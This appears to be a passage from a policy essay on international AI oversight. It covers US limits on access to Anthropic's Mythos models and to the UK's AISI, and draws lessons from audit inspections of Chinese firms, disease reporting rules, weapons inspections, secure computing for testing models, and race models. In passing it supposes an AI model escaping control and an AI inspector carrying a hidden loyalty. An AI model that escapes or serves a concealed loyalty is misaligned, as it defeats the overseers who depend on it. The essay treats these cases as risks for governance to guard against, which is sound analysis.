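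Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the letter, but the number of partners comes from other sources. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, would get the model. A source gave Reuters a similar figure, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

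Earlier in June about 200 firms had access to Mythos, and Anthropic was extending the programme to organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the group whose access was restored as "a set of US organizations", so foreign users had to wait. Caution alone could explain this choice, since American officials can investigate an American bank more easily than a German one, but it also gave American defenders a head start.

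On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. The administration had asked for this limit but had not ordered it. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since it had just seen a rival lose two products overnight.

The June order also affected governments that test models. A British minister had told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic credits AISI in its statement with helping to test Fable's safeguards, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for such testers. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, July 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting of national safety institutes in Seoul asked for earlier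 access to relevant US government information before any similar action.

A new American policy on previewing AI models made further disputes likely. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order of early June under which developers voluntarily show their most powerful models to the US government before anyone else. The threshold for inclusion is classified, so other countries can't know which models the policy covers. The paper contrasts this with the AI Act, which publicly sets out the EU's rights to demand documents and test models.

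### The dispute over AISI's access

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

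On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

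The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the United States had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

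Named officials have confirmed only parts of this account.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked developers to hold models back | Politico's two unnamed sources, one a senior US official; an unnamed British official, to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request | No official or company on the record |
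| The United States withdrew the request | The Telegraph and Bloomberg. Narayan confirmed that Britain would have access; the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters |
| AISI has since tested a model before release | OpenAI, about GPT-6.2 Astra |

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the American request. This is plausible, given Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government. Some British officials already suspected this link in early September, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relayed a Financial Times report. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, so the request either came later or didn't prevent tests of every model.

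Anthropic itself doesn't seem to have objected to British access. According to FedScoop (2026), about a week after the launch an executive, Teresa Carlson, said the company's goal was for the "five eye community" (the intelligence partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to have all its tools. Her remark was a sales pitch, so it isn't strong evidence of the company's position.

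The reported request was for a delay, but a delay can have the same effect as a ban. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days for outside testing. If the American review takes 25 of them, AISI has five left, and if it takes all 30, AISI gets the model on the same day as customers.

The American case for going first has some merit, because a government that learns a model can break into its computers would want to repair them before more people try. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, and British testers might find flaws the Americans had missed. Lara Thurnherr's paper *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes which kinds of information the two institutes should share with the wider network, which they should withhold and which they should judge case by case. Under that approach, American officials could delay sharing the details of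 an unrepaired flaw while AISI tested the rest of the model.

Politics may have played a part. The request became public while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the UN in New York, promoting common global rules for AI with a leading role for AISI. Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme". Withholding models would have weakened Burnham's case, but no public evidence shows that this was the purpose.

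When Bloomberg asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If AISI did not get access to another model, the public might not hear of it. Narayan told Parliament in January that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

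A British law could make access more secure. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group in London, called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a law might have helped in September, when the White House had only made a request, because Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to share. It would have helped much less in June, when Anthropic was under a US legal order, because a British court could have fined the company for obeying the order but couldn't have protected it from the consequences of breaking it.

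### Chinese companies' audit files

American officials took the opposite side in a similar dispute with China for more than a decade. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. A firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and accept inspection, even if it works abroad.

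Inspectors want to read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found. The published opinion is mostly standard wording and doesn't show whether anybody confirmed the bank balances. An AI overseer has the same problem when it receives a developer's summary without the test results.

China let its companies sell shares in New York but kept inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, from seeing the audit papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets. These concerns were partly justified, because an oil company's files might well describe reserves or military customers. But the refusal also hid poor audits, and several Chinese companies had already been found to have invented much of their business.

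Early attempts to get the papers achieved little. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese arms of the largest accounting firms, which had refused to hand over papers for fraud investigations, saying Chinese law forbade it. A judge barred them from auditing American-listed companies for six months, but they appealed, and in 2015 four of them settled for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request papers for investigations but not carry out regular inspections.

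In April 2020, the Chinese café chain Luckin Coffee disclosed that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. Its American shareholders lost most of their money. That December, President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies were at risk, and Congress was considering shortening the deadline to two years, which it did in December 2022.

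In August 2022 China agreed to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect Chinese audit firms. The PCAOB could choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete audit papers and question staff. Chinese regulators stressed that they could inspect American firms too, which probably made the agreement easier to defend at home.

More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven, they found that the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. The companies' accounts weren't necessarily false, and the PCAOB said first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. But investors had relied on such audits for years without anyone checking them.

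In December 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking inspections. A year later it fined PwC's firms in Hong Kong and mainland China a combined $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Inspectors returned in 2023 and 2024, and the board did not reinstate the finding in either year.

The threat did not give inspectors access to every company's audit papers. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of the listing, but leaving also prevented inspectors from examining their auditors' papers in future. A frontier developer with military customers could similarly leave a foreign market instead of opening its records.

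### China's data laws

Chinese companies often can't cooperate with a foreign overseer even if they want to, because several laws require them to get official approval first:

- Under Article 177 of the Securities Law, in force since March 2020, foreign securities regulators can't collect evidence directly in China, and nobody may send them documents about securities business without permission.
- Article 36 of the Data Security Law, the rule that could stop Chinese firms from answering the EU's AI Office, carries fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) for serious violations and can cost a company its business licence.
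- The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data.
- The State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", which aren't officially state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked.

These laws could cover a frontier developer's test logs, training data and incident records. The definitions are vague, and officials risk very little by refusing a transfer but may lose their careers if they approve one that later proves sensitive.

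But the laws let the government approve access, and it can do so quickly when it wants to. China let the PCAOB in without repealing Article 177. This suits a government that wants to bargain, since it can grant or withdraw access without changing the law.

American export law had much the same effect in June, although an American company can usually answer a foreign overseer until its government intervenes, whereas a Chinese company needs permission first. An authority would therefore need Chinese officials to approve a list of disclosures in advance, and the United States to make a binding promise not to interfere.

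### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

Governments can also withhold bad news by reporting it late. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are meant to prevent this for disease outbreaks and other health emergencies. Under the current version, which governments adopted in 2005, health officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event. They consider four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
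- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A state that used all the time allowed would therefore report after three days. States must report a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, whatever the answers.

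Governments wrote these rules largely because of SARS. The first known case appeared in southern China in November 2002, when states had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. On 10 February 2003, ProMED, an email service for disease specialists, published a question about rumoured deaths in Guangzhou. The next day, 87 days after the first case, China reported 305 cases and five deaths to the WHO.

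Officials continued to hide cases in Beijing until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that army hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. Within two weeks China had dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339.

The 2005 International Health Regulations let the WHO take a report from a doctor, a newspaper or another government and ask the state concerned to verify it. The state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it doesn't accept the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger justifies it. A government therefore gains less by keeping quiet, since the WHO may learn of an outbreak anyway.

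This partly worked with COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and from ProMED, not from a formal notification by China. It asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. These sources revealed the outbreak early, but they couldn't show how easily the disease spread. China did not confirm that people were infecting each other until 20 January.

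China was also slow to release the virus's genetic sequence. A team in Shanghai published it on 11 January without official approval, more than a week after government laboratories had first worked it out. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers on the virus's origins said China still hadn't provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients.

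The WHO can't fine states that report outbreaks late, and other countries may punish those that report promptly. In November 2021 South Africa reported the Omicron variant soon after its scientists identified it. Within days dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa, though the variant was already spreading elsewhere. A government that discovered a dangerous escape by an AI model might likewise delay reporting it for fear of lawsuits and bans on its companies' products.

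### What might work against the United States and China

China opened the audit files under the threat that its companies would lose market access, after years of negotiation had failed. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors and the law gave the SEC little discretion to exempt them. China could also avoid the penalty by opening a fairly narrow set of files.

These conditions would be hard to reproduce for AI. Few countries are in a position to ban American models, and the US government could cut off their access first, as it did to foreign users in June. China depends less on foreign customers than its listed companies did on American investors. Its developers also release many of their models as free downloads, which are hard to ban.

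Chips would give the United States more influence over China, but Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced ones since 2022, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to sell more of them in return for access, but it would then have to give up part of its own lead in AI to learn about China's progress.

An AI authority could use independent sources more easily than inspections, because no government would have to admit an inspector. It could adopt the health rules almost unchanged by accepting reports from victims and researchers, giving the home state 24 hours to respond, and warning other states if the home state refused to help.

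In both countries, independent sources would work best for incidents with an outside victim, such as the Hugging Face attack. Anyone can also test the models that Chinese developers publish for download. Independent sources would reveal least about models that a company uses only internally, particularly in China, where employees risk more by talking to outsiders.

Reciprocity has worked between rivals that each had something the other wanted to see. From 2011, the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Each accepted foreign inspectors so that it could send its own. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States and China could make a similar exchange over AI, because each has developers that the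 other would like to inspect, but it would probably be just as vulnerable to unrelated disputes.

Britain has no comparable group of developers to open to inspection, but it has good testers. If AISI finds flaws that American officials have missed, the United States loses useful information by withholding models from the institute. Britain's testing ability may have helped in October, although Narayan credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a summit with King Charles.

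Publicity can work faster than any of these. Washington was reported to have changed its position about a month after the first reports that AISI had missed a model, though Narayan's lobbying may have contributed more to the change. Publicity is more likely to work on the United States than on China, because members of Congress can take up a story and journalists can keep asking about it. In China, police reprimanded the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about the new disease in December 2019.

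South Africa's experience shows that publicity can also harm the governments that report first. An AI authority could reduce that risk by immediately warning the companies and countries in danger, but waiting a few days before publicly naming a state that had reported promptly. It would not delay naming a state that had kept quiet until someone else reported the incident.

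## The risks of pooling sensitive information

Governments and companies sometimes have good reasons to keep information from an overseer. An AI authority would collect test results, training plans and details of unfixed security flaws that rival companies now hold separately, so one leak could expose every company's information. A member government could also use the information for purposes the companies never agreed to.

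Sharing information can be dangerous even if nobody leaks or misuses it. Developers who learn that a rival is close behind may cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Encryption helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't prevent this kind of racing if the authority itself tells companies how they compare.

### Inspectors, spies and hackers

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and much of its equipment. Iraq kept moving evidence, so in the mid-1990s UNSCOM began intercepting the radio messages of the security units it suspected, which also guarded Saddam Hussein.

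The United States supplied equipment and helped to decode the messages. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the operation to spy on Iraq's leaders for their own purposes. American and British forces had bombed Iraq the previous December, and Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said the intercepts had helped planners choose targets. American officials said they had been helping the inspectors do their job. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, and now it had evidence. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and UN weapons inspectors didn't work there again until November 2002.

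The successor body hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. An AI authority should copy both rules, because its test results would also be useful for both safety and spying. From a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, a safety official can learn how dangerous the model is, and an intelligence agency can learn what it could do with a copy. A one-way flow may be hard to maintain, though, since the authority would depend on national agencies to find hidden chips, and those agencies may want something in return.

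Foreign spies would also target the authority directly. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The officers had equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW had been analysing the nerve agent from an attack in Salisbury, England, which the UK blamed on Russia.

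Most leaks are less dramatic. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran go to its member states and usually reach news agencies within hours.

Developers aren't perfectly secure either. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies. A company at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need level 4 or 5 to stop a capable state. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached level 3. An authority with average security might therefore add little to the risk that a foreign state steals one company's secrets, but it would add more to the risk that somebody steals every company's secrets at once.

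### The drug companies' objection

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1995 its member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. PhRMA, the main American trade group for drug companies, opposed routine visits. Its member companies feared that visitors would learn how they grew microbes or purified vaccines. Letting visitors take samples could be riskier still, because a rival might grow a company's specially bred strain from a few cells. Even an unfounded suspicion of making weapons could ruin a company's reputation.

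In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without catching violators, and the negotiations collapsed. The industry's objection was probably only part of the reason for the rejection, because the government also had its own biodefence work to protect.

American chemical manufacturers had faced a similar threat but still supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had helped shape its rules and opened plants for trial inspections, so they knew what inspectors would ask to see. The UK ran practice inspections at drug and vaccine plants in the 1990s and concluded that inspectors could do their work without taking secrets away. These cases suggest that the drug companies' problem could be solved, but only with their cooperation.

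AI developers have more in common with the drug companies, because a stolen model, like a microbe, can be multiplied without limit from a single copy. Any inspection scheme therefore has to keep the weights from leaving the building, and developers are more likely to trust a scheme to do this if they have tried it first.

### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that hide anything unrelated to the question being checked. The strictest test of this approach would be a challenge inspection. *CWC Treaty Article 09* lets any member state request one at any site in another member state. No citizen of either state may join the inspection team.

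The procedure runs to a timetable in the convention's verification annex, reproduced in FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. These are the latest times allowed at a site that the state has never declared:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country | The state learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
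| 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary in the request or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours | Inspectors reach the boundary, where they can watch the exits and take air and soil samples |
| 108 hours | Negotiations over the boundary have ended, and inspectors go inside |

Once they reach the site, the two sides work out what the inspectors may see:

1. The site's staff brief the inspectors and can point out equipment, papers or rooms that they consider sensitive and irrelevant.
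2. The inspectors write a plan that names the areas they want to enter. They should begin with the least intrusive methods.
3. The two sides negotiate. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or admit only one inspector to a room. It may let inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals or their traces are present.
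4. If the state keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It could lift part of the cover, for example, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
5. The inspectors discard any material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The fourth step prevents states from using managed access to refuse scrutiny. A state may protect its national security, but it must still address the suspicion and may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

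The rules for chemical weapons inspections would need some changes to work for AI. A state can have five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. Nerve agents leave traces for much longer than that, but a company could delete a log in seconds. Inspectors may search lorries leaving the site, but not people or their private cars, so an employee could walk out with a model on a portable drive. The rules also allow computers to be logged off, which would hide what AI inspectors had come to see.

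If a developer sent the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of its records every day, inspectors who arrived months later could check whether any logs had been deleted or changed. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the records but changes completely if anybody alters them. Software developers use such fingerprints routinely, so this could start at once. The fingerprints wouldn't help with events that the company had never logged.

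### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Investigators had confirmed several chemical attacks in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, but Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called such a request "uncharted territory".

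Besides fearing embarrassment and retaliation, a state may hesitate to request an investigation because it must include all appropriate information behind its suspicion. A government that learned of a hidden laboratory from a spy might prefer to say nothing. The OPCW's council can also consider making a state pay part of the costs if it decides that the state has abused the right to make a request. Governments have to make this decision themselves because the convention doesn't allow the OPCW's staff to start an investigation on their own, as the director-general reminded members in OPCW (2025).

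Governments have found gentler alternatives to the OPCW's challenge procedure. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany, Iraq and the UK without anyone using that procedure. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government expressed concern about reports of chemical attacks in Sudan and called on the Sudanese government to publish the findings of its own investigation.

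Preparations have suffered too. By the end of May 2025, 51 member states still hadn't told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter their country, although the convention requires them to.

The right to challenge may have discouraged some cheating, but nobody can measure that. Because no state has used it, managed access has never been tested in the hardest case, where a state has something to hide and didn't invite the inspectors. The OPCW's routine visits to declared plants are better evidence that inspectors can keep commercial secrets. For AI, this favours random visits, which nobody has to justify with an accusation or a spy's report.

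### Technical protections for AI secrets

The easiest way to protect a model is to have testers work in the developer's offices or on its servers, so the weights never leave. Governments could do this now. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. But testers remember what they see, and the developer may be able to watch them and learn their questions. Testing on the premises also doesn't satisfy a government that objects to foreigners seeing the model at all, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June.

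A secure computing environment lets an authority test a developer's model without either party seeing what the other put in. It is an isolated part of a chip that runs only software both parties have approved. The developer loads the model, the authority loads its test questions, and the environment releases only the agreed result. It can also check that the model under test is the same one the developer trained or sold, which prevents the developer from submitting a less dangerous version.

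Nvidia sells chips with a version of this feature, called Confidential Computing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of such tests soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Researchers keep finding flaws in related technology, which supports that doubt. For now, a secure environment protects reasonably well against a curious inspector but poorly against a foreign intelligence agency.

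Baker and colleagues propose adding physical security by building small computing clusters that rival states could guard together. Inspectors could re-run part of a company's work there without either side being able to copy it. Nobody has built one for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order", because every party would have to trust the building, the chips and the people who installed them.

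Some mathematical proofs can show that a company has met a rule while revealing nothing else. A well-known illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind inspector who thinks they are identical. The inspector hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees colour can always tell whether he swapped them. Someone who is bluffing guesses right half the time:

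- After one round, a bluffer has a 50% chance of getting away with it.
- After 20 rounds, the chance is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince an inspector that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to show that its recorded training runs stayed below a compute threshold, without disclosing how far below.

These proofs take a lot of computing power. In 2024, cryptographers could prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, a tiny fraction of which is needed to run the pass itself. Proving an entire frontier training run is far out of reach. A proof also covers only the data that the company feeds into it. If the company leaves out a secret training run, the proof will still be valid even though the conclusion is wrong.

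In addition to cryptographic puzzles for chips, Belfield suggests giving data centre auditors detailed usage reports with the customers' names removed. Removing the names would do little to hide frontier developers, however. If only four companies in the world rent 50,000 chips at a time, an auditor can probably guess which one a report describes.

Scher and Thiergart also consider using an AI system as the inspector. It would examine a developer's model and report only the agreed result. This could answer complicated questions that no existing proof can handle, but both sides would have to be sure that nobody had given the inspector a hidden loyalty. Their caution seems right, since testers can't yet rule out hidden loyalties in ordinary models.

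Finally, the authority can sort recipients into tiers, so that each receives only what it needs. Suppose everyone with access to a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is then 39% if 500 people have access and 3% if 30 do. Each of Mehta's working groups, for example, receives only the reports in its own field. Employees of AI companies could serve in these groups for limited periods, but would have to step aside when a case involved their employer.

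| Protection | What it protects | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of records | Contents of logs until an inspection | Misses events that nobody logged | Ready |
| Testing on the premises | Weights and code | Testers see and remember details; developers may see the tests | Ready |
| Secure computing environment | Weights from testers, tests from developers | States may break the chips | Basic versions exist |
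| Jointly guarded cluster | Training data, code and weights during re-runs | Every party must trust the hardware | Not built |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except whether the rule was met | Costly; blind to omissions | Works for small tasks |
| Tiers of recipients | Secrets after the authority has them | Fewer people can spot mistakes | Ready |

Three of the six methods are ready, and an authority could combine them from its first day. They would protect commercial secrets fairly well. They are less suited to two hostile states that each expect the other to attack the system, and the unfinished methods matter most in that case.

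### When the overseer is the threat

All of these measures assume that the authority wants to protect the information. Mehta considers what could happen if the body that collects safety reports abuses them. It could monitor companies' capabilities on the pretext of safety, press them to help intelligence services, demand backdoors into their models, or punish companies that had lost political favour. His proposal concerns national coordinators, but an international authority could do much of this on behalf of a powerful member.

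A later government can misuse a reporting system that was set up with good intentions. Companies might agree to report voluntarily to officials they trust, then find a few years later that different officials are using the same scheme to coerce them. Even accurate information could be used this way. Every frontier developer has some worrying test results, so an official who wanted to harm one company could act on its results and ignore those of its competitors.

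Mehta proposes several remedies:

- A law that limits what officials may use the reports for, with penalties for other uses.
- Reports that leave out model weights, users' data and commercially sensitive details.
- An oversight board that includes companies and civil society, and publishes how officials have used their access to the data.
- A right to challenge important decisions in court.
- An expiry date, so that the scheme ends unless legislators renew it.

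Collecting less information is the most reliable remedy, because information the authority never holds can't be stolen from it or misused by its staff. But it also weakens oversight the most. Officials can't run some of the deeper tests without the weights, and they may miss the reason a model is dangerous if they don't have commercial details. The authority could reduce this loss by examining sensitive material on the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions.

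A legal limit on how the information is used is weaker, because intelligence officers rarely disclose what they have read. Enforcing it would require a record of everyone who opens a file, which the oversight board could inspect. The expiry date works well for ending a scheme that nobody wants any more, but officials who want to keep the scheme for improper reasons will lobby to renew it.

Baker and colleagues worry particularly about monitoring tools that can also be used for enforcement. If chips need regular licences, for example, whoever issues them could cripple a data centre. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

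### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

Secrecy may have another benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

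A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing. If it chooses safety level *s*, the team behind has two options:

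- It can concede. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so conceding is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. To get the higher score, it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its AI works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d*.

Conceding is at least as good when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the smaller of *d*/*e* and 1, which matches the formula in the paper.

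With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. At that level, the team behind gets 0.2 whether it concedes or overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the team behind would get 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.24 by conceding, so it would overtake and the leader would lose. If the gap were 0.06, the leader's safety would fall to 0.1. If the gap were 0.6 or more, the leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

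Knowing about a small gap is thus dangerous, and knowing about a large one is reassuring. To find the overall effect, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and μ, and compare three situations. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
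|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, wide range (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, narrow range (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, and the paper finds that this always holds. Its abstract also says that danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but the paper acknowledges an exception, which the second row shows. If rivals are less hostile and cutting corners matters a lot, the danger can be lower when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

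Making capabilities public changes which teams take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. Once teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are closely matched.

Frontier developers can't be completely ignorant, because they test their own models constantly and can try each other's products, though they know less about rivals' unreleased models. The useful comparison for an authority is therefore between the last two columns, and the model has no single result for it.

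### When openness makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but add luck. The chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

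When *m* is 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a team a 60% chance of winning when *m* is 2, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the *d*/*e* of the earlier model.

Adding luck to the model changes the conclusion, making public information safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In one example, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6. If luck matters a lot, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so learning that they are close does less harm. Rivals still benefit from learning that they are far apart. As in the earlier model, states that don't know their own capability are never worse off than states that know only their own.

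Accurate information about a rival may slow a race or speed it up, and Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Knowing this earlier might have prevented some of the rush. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 revealed a close race, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.

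These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit. The missile case also involves a false boast, which is worse than silence. Still, that case suggests that an authority with verified figures could calm a race started by rumours.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- How decisive a lead is. AI companies have overtaken each other repeatedly, so small leads haven't settled much so far. A model that could rapidly improve its successor might change that, and governments may act on the belief that it will.
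- How hostile the rivals are. More enmity makes every race more dangerous and generally strengthens the case for secrecy about capabilities.
- What a large gap does. In both models it reassures the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that other researchers found larger gaps riskier when enmity was high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a weaker competitor waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that it is only moderately hostile or not very capable.
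- Whether only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter just as much, each side has less reason to take them, because the other can ruin the result anyway. With enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula then gives only 55% of the original safety level, unless a state was already at the maximum. Frontier AI looks more like this case, since developers in second and third place also run powerful models.

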